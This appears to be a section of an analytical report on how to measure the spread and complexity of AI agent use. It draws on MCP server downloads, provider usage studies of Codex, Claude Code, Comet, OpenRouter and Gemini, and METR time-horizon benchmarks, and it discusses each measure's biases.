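Smithery counts how often people use servers through its software, including remote servers. Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's counts for January to August 2025. In the main text, IT tools account for about 80% of uses on Smithery and 90% of downloads, and Stein concludes that the download data are skewed slightly towards developers. But in the appendix, the Smithery figures are lower and the gap between uses and downloads is larger.

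| Kind of work | Share of npm and PyPI server downloads | Share of Smithery server uses | Share of Smithery uses, with every tool credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT systems | 90% | 65% | 75% |
| Business, finance and customer service | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Scientific research and technical analysis | 3% | 23% | 6% |

Crediting every tool, as Stein does, changes the ranking of domains, as the last two columns show. Science is the second-largest domain when each use of a server counts once, but business overtakes it when each tool receives credit.

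Smithery's users are also likely to be developers, so similar results there would be weak evidence about office workers. Its totals may include past uses of defunct servers, since *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* found only 56 of 150 Smithery servers reachable.

The owner of a server can count the calls it receives. Atlassian, which makes project management software, reports that its MCP server receives more than five million tool calls every working day from over one million monthly users. That is roughly 105 million calls in a month with 21 working days, or about five per user per working day. Atlassian hosts the server, so people can use it without downloading a package. In February 2026, npm and PyPI recorded 14 million downloads for all of Stein's matched servers combined. One download can lead to thousands of calls or none, so this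 total can't be compared directly with Atlassian's call count.

Atlassian's breakdown is more informative than its total. Nearly a third of the calls write data, and 44% of users work outside software teams. The share of writes is about half the share of action tools in Stein's download data. The two shares can differ even on a single server. A server with ten tools that write and five that read would have an action share of 67% under Stein's method, even if agents read two records for every one they changed. Atlassian published these figures to promote its product, and they cover only its own customers, but they show that people outside software teams can make up a large share of a remote server's users.

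The most useful figure from a server's owner may be the share of activity that comes from agents. In the Model Context Protocol project's July 2026 announcement, Honeycomb, whose product helps engineers monitor software, says agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. This share shows how much of the work agents do, whereas a count of agent queries could rise just because the company gained customers. Stein proposes a similar measure for finance, the share of all transactions that agents carry out.

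No public source combines such counts across companies, though network operators might be able to provide a partial total. *Characterizing Network Centralization* found that 65 of the 76 remote servers it could reach were on Cloudflare's network. Most of these were Smithery servers, which all share one hosting domain, but at least nine of the 20 servers from the official registry also used Cloudflare.

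### Projects that declare a server

Counting software projects instead of downloads also reduces the effect of automated builds. A project can include a configuration file that lists the MCP servers its developers' agents should connect to. Tounoussi and colleagues searched public repositories for these files and found 9,200 server declarations. They matched 5,975 of these (65%) to a known server, which left 5,138 distinct project-server pairs.

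A project that rebuilds its software 1,000 times a day counts once in these data. The files can also list remote servers, which download counts leave out. A declaration shows only that someone configured a connection, not that an agent used it. The data also exclude private projects, and Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet measured how often they match a declaration to the wrong server. The method would work best as a check on download rankings. If a server ranks near the top for downloads but hardly any projects declare it, automated traffic is a likely explanation for its rank.

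### Where the downloads come from

PyPI's public data include the country of each download, based on the computer's IP address. Stein had no equivalent data for npm. Of 11,174 servers with action tools, 2,467 had any download data and 528 (under 5%) had data by country. The country data end in October 2025.

Stein reports that the United States accounts for about half of these downloads, Western Europe for about 20%, China and Singapore for 5% each, and South Korea for 2.3%. Other parts of the paper give different figures:

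| | Main results | Comparison with other studies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 50% | 49.7% | 57% |
| China | 5% | 11% | 5% |

The comparison with other studies covers all types of tools, while the main results cover only servers with action tools. This might explain the two figures for China, but not the 57% for the United States. The paper also gives two totals for downloads in the country data, 11.91 million and 6.73 million. The United States clearly has the largest share in this dataset, but China's share is uncertain by a factor of two.

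An IP address shows where the downloading computer is, which may not be where the user is. Suppose 100 users each download a server once, and 35 of them are in the United States. Automated builds add 50 downloads, 40 of them from American data centres. The United States then has 50% of downloads (75 of 150) but 35% of users. Singapore's share suggests that this kind of distortion affects the real data. Singapore has about six million people, yet its share matches China's in the main results, probably because many companies run cloud computers there.

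Mirrors also distort the country figures. If a Chinese mirror downloads a package once and 10,000 people install it from there, PyPI records one download in China. Stein acknowledges that PyPI's users are mostly Western and that the data may understate activity in regions with other distribution channels. The results are therefore a poor basis for comparing the use of agents in the United States and China.

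The country data may be more useful for individual servers. For example, more than 80% of the downloads of `metatrader-mcp-server`, which lets agents make financial trades, came from Cyprus. A financial regulator there would have good reason to ask local brokers about it. The downloads might come from dozens of firms trying the server, or from one firm whose build machine downloads it repeatedly.

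### Newer figures in other units

Stein's download series ends in February 2026. More recent figures are for downloads of the software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build MCP servers and the programs that connect to them. By the end of the protocol's first year, Anthropic had reported over 97 million SDK downloads a month (cited in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026). In July 2026, Anthropic put the monthly figure at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, while the MCP project put it at close to half a billion across its four main SDKs.

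SDK downloads rose fourfold in seven months, doubling about every 3.5 months. They include some activity that server downloads miss, since a bank that writes a private server will usually download an SDK to build it. But they don't show what the server does, and automated builds can inflate them just as easily as they inflate server downloads. They also can't extend Stein's series, which counts server downloads. Plotting February's 14 million server downloads next to July's 400 million SDK downloads would show a 29-fold rise in five months, nearly all of it because the two figures count different things.

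Chidambaram and colleagues also counted new GitHub projects related to MCP. The monthly number rose from 1,918 in January 2026 to 4,026 in March, then fell by about 15% a month until the data end in June. They counted only projects with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 saved changes, so the fall is probably due to newer projects having had less time to qualify. These figures suggest that developers' interest kept growing after Stein's series ended, but they don't measure whether people used the projects.

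### From downloads to a number of agents

The number of users behind 14 million monthly downloads depends on assumptions that the download data can't test. If automated systems make 90% of the downloads, and each person who downloads directly makes five a month by installing several servers and updating them, there are 280,000 users. If automated systems make only half, each person who downloads directly makes one, and nine of every ten users install from stored copies or mirrors that the count misses, there are 70 million users, 250 times as many.

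The number of agents is even harder to estimate, because a person who installs one server can run dozens of agents from it or none.

Downloads are better suited to ranking tools and following trends, if the counting method stays the same and the differences are large. IT work ranks first in downloads, in both versions of the Smithery data, and among published tools, so its lead does not depend on the measure. Second place does depend on the measure, with business second in the download data and science second in Smithery's count of server uses. A regulator could reasonably use the download rankings to choose which servers to investigate, but would need records from the companies that run those servers to learn how much agents use them.

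## Measuring reach and use from provider records

A company that runs an agent or its model can use its records to measure much of what download figures don't show, including how many people use the agent, how often it calls tools and what work it does. These records also contain private conversations, so companies usually have a model, rather than staff, read them. How they set this up affects which uses appear in the published results. The choice of what to count also affects the results, because a small group of users can account for nearly all tool calls.

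### From private conversations to published figures

Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, describe one such process in detail. They studied 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 with the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google's search engine, and the Gemini API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. Their system works in five steps:

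1. Filters remove contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information, and random codes replace the identifiers in the logs.
2. A model sorts the interactions into work and non-work and writes a short summary of each. The system then discards the full text.
3. A clustering program groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model labels each group.
4. The system deletes any group with fewer than ten users.
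5. A model matches the remaining groups to O*NET tasks or, outside work, to activities in the US time-use survey.

Some information is lost before the first step. Google did not have the content of paid API requests, which include business use through Google Cloud, so many of the agents that companies build on Gemini are probably missing. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. OpenRouter labels the subject of only about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who agreed to share data in return for lower prices. These users are unlikely to include organizations with strict confidentiality rules, such as some banks.

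Removing financial and health information protects users, but it may also make payments and prescriptions harder to recognise. The summaries contain only the details needed for the planned classification, which limits the questions researchers can answer later. For example, a summary of the consultant's request might mention that an assistant moved a meeting but not whether she approved the email, and researchers couldn't check because the full text would be gone.

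The labels also contain errors. Google tested for them partly with artificial conversations written to fit known categories, which may be easier to classify than real ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a stronger check for one label by comparing it with the product's automatic records. More than 90% of the Claude Code sessions that a model described as creating or modifying code showed code changes in those records.

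### Why rare uses disappear

Suppose a provider's agents carry out ten million tasks in a month, and 300 people each ask an agent once to order a prescription medicine. A 1% random sample would contain about three of these tasks. If the provider deletes groups with fewer than ten users, this use would be missing from the results 99.9% of the time. A 5% sample would contain about 15 of the tasks, and the provider would keep the group about 93% of the time, if the clustering program put them all together.

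A larger sample won't necessarily reveal a use that only a few customers account for. Anthropic sets minimums for both tool calls and customers in its study of API traffic, and notes that tasks performed by only a few customers will not appear. If one bank's agent made a million payments, they would meet the minimum for calls but not for customers, so the study would omit them. A financial regulator would probably care more about that agent than about a million people using agents to book restaurants. If a use is missing from a provider's results, that is therefore very weak evidence that nobody is doing it.

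An alternative is to draw up a list of tasks and count each one, however rare. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) did this for Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. The study used a model to sort agent requests from 100,000 randomly chosen users into 90 tasks. The model labelled 0.18% of requests as buying or selling stocks. A share this small is unreliable, because the model's task labels matched the reference answers only 81% of the time in a test on 1,000 requests. If the model wrongly gave the stock-trading label to one in 500 of the other requests, errors alone would produce a share of 0.2%.

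A regulator could also ask a provider to search all its traffic for one use and report only the total. In the prescription example, a model that wrongly flagged one task in 1,000 would return about 10,000 false alarms along with the 300 real cases. The provider would need to check all the flagged tasks more carefully, but a second model could feasibly read that many.

### Users, sessions, tool calls and tokens

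Suppose 90 people use a booking agent once a week and 10 people use a coding agent five times a week. The booking agent makes five tool calls per session and the coding agent makes 200. The booking agent processes 5,000 tokens (the words or parts of words that models read and write) per call, and the coding agent processes 20,000 because it has to read a lot of code.

| Weekly total | Booking agent | Coding agent | Coding agent's share |
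|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Sessions | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| Tool calls | 450 | 10,000 | 96% |
| Tokens | 2.25 million | 200 million | 99% |

Users are the best unit for measuring how widely people have adopted agents, while tool calls are better for estimating how many chances an agent has to do damage. Tokens mostly measure computing work, and like tool calls, their number can change when use does not. On OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average request grew from about 1,650 tokens to more than 6,400 in under two years, so token use would have nearly quadrupled even if the number of requests had stayed the same.

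The effect of the unit is just as clear in OpenAI's data on Codex, its agent for coding and other work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

| Type of account | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
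| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

These figures imply that in organisations, the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average active user did with ChatGPT. Among individuals, the ratio was at least 20.

A product's share of tokens depends on how researchers average it. The average engineer with an organisational account generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all tokens these engineers generated. The first figure weights each engineer equally, while the heaviest users largely determine the second. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

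The number of users also differs from the number of agents at work. In one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least five agents at once at some point, while about two-thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time.

The share of people who use agents also depends on how an agent is defined. Johnston and colleagues treat Codex as agentic and ChatGPT as conversational, but acknowledge that the division is imperfect. About 60% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 22% of ChatGPT turns. If ChatGPT has more than 2.8 times as many turns as Codex, most turns that involve tools happen in ChatGPT. That is likely, given how few individuals use Codex. "Under 1%" is therefore the share of individual users who have adopted Codex, and the share who use agents in the broad sense must be higher.

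### The main studies and their samples

| Product | Period | Sample | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | To June 2026 | Accounts of individuals, organisations and OpenAI staff, with samples of 0.1% to 4% of outside users for some results | Agents from other companies |
| Claude API | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 998,481 tool calls | Links between calls in the same session |
| Claude Code | October 2025 to April 2026 | About 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people | Runs without a person present |
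| Comet | July to October 2025 | Millions of users, with 100,000 agent users for the task results | Business accounts and mobile use |
| OpenRouter | Mostly November 2024 to November 2025 | Over 100 trillion tokens, with subject labels for about 0.25% of prompts | Requests sent directly to model companies |
| Gemini and AI Mode | April 2026 | 14.65 million interactions | Agentic coding and the content of paid API requests |

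The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Growth was fastest among people who are not software developers. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of non-developers using it rose 189-fold from August 2025 on organisational accounts and 137-fold on individual accounts.

Those two multiples may be too high. Johnston and colleagues classified users by their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, so anyone who tried Codex in August 2025 and soon stopped using it would have no classification. If the researchers left such people out, the starting count would be too low. The fivefold rise in total users doesn't have this problem.

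Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field had more than a few percent. The Decoder's news report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstates this result, since just over half of the calls were for something else. Counting tool calls rather than sessions probably also inflates software's share. If software sessions took ten times as many calls as other sessions, half of all calls would come from only 9% of sessions. The sample has almost a million calls, so the sampling error is under half a percentage point, but that margin doesn't account for this kind of distortion.

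People also use coding agents for other work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on data analysis or writing documents roughly doubled, from 10% to 20%. In a typical session, a person sends about four prompts, and each sets off about ten actions. Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person's involvement, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. A regulator concerned about supervision would most want to examine those sessions.

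Yang and colleagues counted a Comet request as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application, such as email. Personal use accounted for 55% of these requests, professional use for 30% and education for 16%. Early adopters, who had access from the first day, were 4.3% of users but made 18.9% of the agentic requests.

Comet's agent mostly looked things up. In requests about flights and other transport, it searched for options 93% of the time and made a booking less than 10% of the time. In the download figures, Stein classes a tool that controls a browser as an action tool, so every installation raises the action share, even if the agent then spends most of its time reading web pages. The Comet data are more than a year old and come from an earlier version of the agent, so bookings may be more common now.

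ATLAS combines data from three Google products but contains little evidence about agents. Iscenko and colleagues found that 14% of conversational use was for work, and applied this percentage to Google's user numbers to estimate that 135 to 260 million people use the products for work each month. This estimate treats a share of interactions as a share of users. If every user made one work request for every six personal ones, only 14% of interactions would be for work even though every user used the products for work.

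### Comparing the share of software work

Stein compares the share of computing work across several sources.

| Source | Computing share | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 30% | Requests from people who work in digital technology |
| Claude API | 52% | Use, by type of task |
| OpenRouter | 58% | Tokens, by subject of the prompt |
| npm and PyPI | 92% | Downloads, with every tool on a server credited |

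The Comet figure isn't comparable with the others because it classifies users rather than tasks. A software engineer who asks Comet to find running shoes counts toward the 30%. Only 3.7% of Comet's agentic requests were for computer programming. If Comet were also measured by task, the shares in the table would range from about 4% to 92%.

Much of this spread comes from who uses each product. Programmers have better tools than a browser assistant for writing code, so they probably use Comet for other things. API customers are mostly developers and companies building products, and people who install packages from npm and PyPI are even more technical. In Stein's table, computing accounted for 36% of use in Claude's chat application and 52% in Anthropic's API in November 2025. Both figures come from one company's analysis, so the gap probably reflects a real difference between the two groups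 of users.

OpenRouter's figure is high in large part because it measures the share of tokens rather than requests. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming requests are three to four times as long as general ones. If computing accounts for 58% of tokens and its requests are that much longer, it accounts for only 26% to 32% of requests.

OpenRouter's subject labels may also be less accurate for agents than for chatbots. The labelling program reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, while the average prompt is 6,000 tokens, or about 24,000 characters in English. Developers often put an agent's standing instructions at the start, so the label may describe the product instead of the user's request. Much of the traffic also doesn't come from agents. According to Stein, requests that led to a tool call accounted for only about 15% of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025.

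Results also depend on when the data were collected. Programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% near the end of the year, so two studies of the service a few months apart could have led to very different conclusions.

Neither these percentages nor their average estimates software's share of all agent use. Adding up usage from different providers would also count some of it twice, because a request that OpenRouter passes to a Claude model can appear in both OpenRouter's and Anthropic's records. A regulator should instead choose the source whose users most resemble the people it is responsible for. Comet is the best of the four for consumers, and the API data are better for businesses that build their own agents.

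### Traces outside the providers' records

Coding agents can leave signs of their work in public GitHub projects, such as commit messages that name an agent as co-author. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Outside researchers can repeat such a count and apply the same rules to agents from every company. The method has the same weaknesses as Stein's search for AI-assisted servers, and a product update that adds or removes the co-author line could suddenly change the measured trend.

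Web traffic is harder to use. Website operators can count agents that identify themselves, but when an agent works in a person's own browser, its traffic may look just like that person's. In the Comet data, Google's document editors accounted for 12% of agentic requests, email services for 11% and LinkedIn for 9%, and the 16 most common sites and groups of sites accounted for 64%. If a few of these operators could recognise agents reliably, they could check the providers' figures for a large share of consumer use.

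Hardware sets a rough upper limit on how much work agents can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li for the research group Epoch AI, combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models. It finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*, 18 November 2026). Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support nearly 80% more agent work.

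Computing capacity doesn't measure use, because companies can run chatbots on the same chips or leave them idle. The number of agents that a given capacity can support also depends on the model. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones.

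Another possible unit is money. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. But OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use AI, so the figure doesn't show what a company with a budget would spend. The figure would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model for the same tasks.

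| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Coding-agent use by OpenAI researchers, at API prices | Doubling monthly in autumn 2026 | 1 month |
| Claude Code users | Twofold, January to mid-February 2026 | About 1.5 months |
| Weekly Codex users | Over fivefold, January to June 2026 | About 2 months |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold in a year | 5.4 months |
| Computing capacity | 2.6-fold in a year | 8.7 months |

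Use of a single product can grow faster than total capacity for a while, because the product can attract users from rivals and agents can take over chips that were serving chatbots. But this can't continue for long. If agents used 10% of the available capacity and the amount they needed doubled every two months, they would use all of it in less than 11 months, even with capacity growing at its present rate. Forecasts of agent use should therefore not extend one product's growth for more than a few months without checking that there would be enough hardware to support it.

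### Companies reporting on their own products

Most of the figures on use come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. The Codex study has two co-authors who work at universities, but OpenAI paid them as contractors. The OpenRouter study has five authors, two from the venture capital firm a16z and three from OpenRouter. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and some of them are unflattering to the companies. For example, OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of its individual users had tried Codex in the previous month.

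The bigger problem is that companies choose what to disclose. Yang and colleagues removed the numbers from the vertical axes of their growth charts, so readers can see the shape of the growth but not its size. OpenAI's 189-fold rise also means little without the starting number. It could be a rise from 100 people to 18,900 or from 10,000 to 1.89 million, which would have very different implications for a regulator.

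Omissions can also affect a study's conclusions. Iscenko and colleagues report no evidence that AI is about to cause massive automation of white-collar work. In their data, attempts to automate a whole task make up less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as design or testing hypotheses. But ATLAS leaves out agentic coding and the content of paid API requests, where businesses would be most likely to automate whole tasks. Its result is good evidence about how people use a chatbot or a search engine, but little evidence about automation by agents.

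Independent data on use are beginning to appear. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a tool from Epoch AI for exploring ChatGPT use, built on metadata from 8.3 million messages. Companies could also make their own studies easier to check, without revealing any conversations, by publishing the number of users, sessions and tool calls for the same month, along with the share of traffic that each filter removed. If a provider reported that its minimum group size removed 20% of tool calls, a regulator would at least know how much activity was missing and could ask whether a few large customers accounted for it.

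## Measuring how complex the delegated tasks are

Counts of requests and tool calls give the same weight to correcting a typo and building an application. Sorting requests by subject helps only a little. Johnston and colleagues point out that their category for writing code includes both one-line changes and complete programs. Researchers estimate how demanding the work is using proxies, such as how long it would take a person, what a freelancer would charge for it, how long the agent runs and how many actions the agent takes. All of these proxies can rise even when the work stays the same.

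### Estimating how long a person would need

The most direct proxy for a task's complexity is an estimate of how long it would take a person. Johnston and colleagues took a random 0.1% sample of individual Codex accounts whose owners let OpenAI train models on their data. They had a small model, gpt-5-mini, read requests from these accounts and estimate how many minutes of hands-on work each would take an experienced person without AI. They instructed it to ignore waiting, approvals, software builds and the agent's own running time.

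| Users with at least one request that would take a person | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran the same model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, so the model can usually tell easy problems from hard ones. But the correlation doesn't show whether the times themselves are accurate, because it would be the same if the model doubled every estimate. The model's estimates were longer than the fastest solvers' times, which Johnston and colleagues attribute partly to the speed of competitive programmers. Contest problems are also short and self-contained, so they provide little evidence about whether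 the model can recognise a full day's work on a large project.

A long task isn't always a complex one. Renaming 5,000 scanned invoices by hand might take two days, but the work is simple and an agent could do it with a short program. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, doesn't count such work as a long task. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The Codex instructions contain no such rule, so renaming the invoices would probably count as a request of more than eight hours.

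### More requests or harder ones

The share of users with at least one long request rises when people simply use Codex more. If a fraction p of requests are long and a user sends n of them, the chance that at least one is long is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 0.5% of requests would take a person eight hours or more. A user who sends ten requests in a month has a 5% chance of sending at least one of these, and a user who sends 60 has a 26% chance. If every user went from ten requests a month to 60, the share of users who send at least one would rise about fivefold, even though the requests were no harder.

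The labelling model's errors add up in the same way. If it wrongly labels one short request in 500 as an eight-hour task, 2% of users who sent ten short requests would appear to have sent a long one, as would 11% of users who sent 60. Errors at that rate could account for the whole December figure, but not the whole May figure.

Using the two thresholds together, one can roughly correct for the amount of use. If long requests occur at random and at the same rate for every user, the average number per user is −ln(1 − s), where s is the share of users with at least one long request.

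| Average per user in a month | December 2025 | May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests of one hour or more | 0.44 | 1.21 | 2.8-fold |
| Requests of eight hours or more | 0.021 | 0.296 | 14-fold |
| Eight-hour requests as a share of those of an hour or more | 5% | 24% | 5-fold |

If people had only sent more of the same requests, both averages would have grown by the same factor. They grew by different factors, which suggests that the mix of requests shifted towards longer tasks. The size of the shift depends on how unevenly people use Codex. If the busiest tenth of users sent about 44% of the requests (a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5), the share in the last row would have risen from 3% to 8%, or about 2.5-fold.

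This correction would be unnecessary if OpenAI published the share of all requests above each threshold, which would measure how hard the tasks are, and the number of requests per user, which would measure how many there are. OpenAI should also report both figures for a fixed group of people who were active throughout, because the user base is growing quickly and newcomers could change the average.

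Even the share of requests can mislead if conversations become shorter or longer. Johnston and colleagues found that the first turn of a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, because people usually assign the main job first and then ask for corrections. Suppose 20% of first turns and 10% of later turns need over an hour. The overall share would be 12% if conversations had five turns and 15% if they had two, so a better model that needed fewer corrections would make the requests look harder. Reporting first turns separately avoids this problem.

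People can also split the same project into a different number of requests. A programmer who used to send eight one-hour requests might now send a single eight-hour one. The project is no harder, but the agent has to do more of it without new instructions. The estimate per request would rise from one hour to eight, while the estimate for the whole conversation would stay at eight hours. Providers could publish both estimates so that readers can tell whether projects are getting larger or people are putting more of each project into one request.

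### What a freelancer would charge

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code used price as a proxy for task complexity. A model estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the researchers calibrated the estimates against a public dataset of real job postings. The average session's estimated value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. It rose by about 43% for building new software, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing it.

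Anthropic advises against reading the prices as literal dollar values because the match between a session and a job posting is imprecise. Comparisons over time are more reliable, since an error that overprices every session by 50% doesn't affect the percentage change. But an error that changes over time would affect it. For instance, if newer versions of Claude write longer explanations of their work, the model that reads the transcripts might price the same job higher.

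Price also combines the number of hours with the hourly rate. Ten hours of data entry at $15 an hour cost the same as one hour of legal review at $150, so a rise in price might mean longer tasks, more specialised tasks or both. Price is therefore more useful alongside human time than as a substitute for it. If human time per session stayed constant while price rose, people would probably be delegating more skilled work.

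The 27% rise in Claude Code is compatible with the much larger growth in long Codex requests. If 99 of 100 requests take an hour and one takes eight, the average is 1.07 hours. If three of the one-hour requests then grow to eight hours, the number of long requests quadruples, but the average rises by only 20%, to 1.28 hours. The average better summarizes ordinary use, while the share of long requests is more useful for finding the most ambitious projects.

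### How long agents run

Running time is the easiest proxy to measure, because the software records it and no model is needed to estimate it. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed Claude Code's turns, including those that ended when the agent asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

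Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which could explain the decline even if no one changed how they worked. Suppose the new users' turns are all short and make up half the total. The longest 0.1% of all turns would then be the longest 0.2% of the established users' turns, so the 99.9th percentile would fall to the old 99.8th. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, describes a rebound in the same data after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, but a few weeks is too short to establish a trend in such rare turns.

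Running time is a poor measure of complexity over longer periods because models get faster. Anthropic offers a mode that generates text 2.5 times faster, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text to 18 minutes. An agent that divides its work among several subagents also finishes sooner. But an agent can also have a long turn without achieving anything, for example by repeating the same failed test for an hour.

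Johnston and colleagues instead added up the running time of all of a person's Codex agents over a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That total had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April. Outside the company, running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% for organisational users and 50% for individuals. The totals include pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses, so agents may have spent some of that time waiting for a slow program.

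Totals of this kind do not measure human working time. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but this figure counts the hours when Claude Code was running. A user who runs four agents for five hours each while attending meetings might contribute 20 hours while typing for only a few minutes.

### Actions, parallel agents and skills

Claude Code sessions average about ten actions per prompt, but about 2% average more than 100, one in 270 more than 200, and one in 2,300 more than 500. These sessions would be a sensible place for a provider to look for ambitious work in its logs, though some may only contain repeated errors.

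The number of actions also depends on who writes the prompt. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task. A typical prompt in a novice's session led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert's. The difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value. A rise in actions per prompt could therefore mean that users had learned to give better instructions, even if their projects had not changed.

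Better models can reduce the number of actions a task takes. METR notes that agents often finish a task with fewer actions than a person because they can write a program in one attempt instead of revising it repeatedly.

The number of agents a person runs at once mainly reflects how they organise their work rather than how complex the tasks are, since three agents might each be correcting a typo. More than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. Agents count as running in parallel if turns in different conversations overlap for more than 30 seconds. The measure uses each person's weekly peak, so someone who ran three agents together for one minute counts the same as someone who did so all week. The average number of agents running during a person's active hours would show more clearly whether parallel work had become routine.

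Use of skills has a similar limitation. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. These include skills that come with the product, such as image generation, so OpenAI could raise the figure by adding more of them. Custom skills are more informative because a person or team has to write down how they want the work done. But they are better evidence that a task is repeated than that it is difficult, since a simple weekly report is well suited to a skill.

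### What time horizons measure

A time horizon also uses human working time, but it measures a model's performance on test tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, introduced it in March 2025. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length.
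2. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and checks for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One can write the curve as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The agent's 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

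The horizons rose quickly until METR's tasks became too easy to measure them well.

| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Nearly 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR (2026) expanded its test suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and the newest models could already do most of the suite. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

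METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers remains exponential, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful, although they rated the attempts of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

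Estimates of the trend in time horizons are more reliable than estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, putting Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

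The doubling time depends on which years are included. The original paper gave about seven months for the period since 2019. METR later calculated about five and a half months for models released since 2023, and Newsroom America gives four months.

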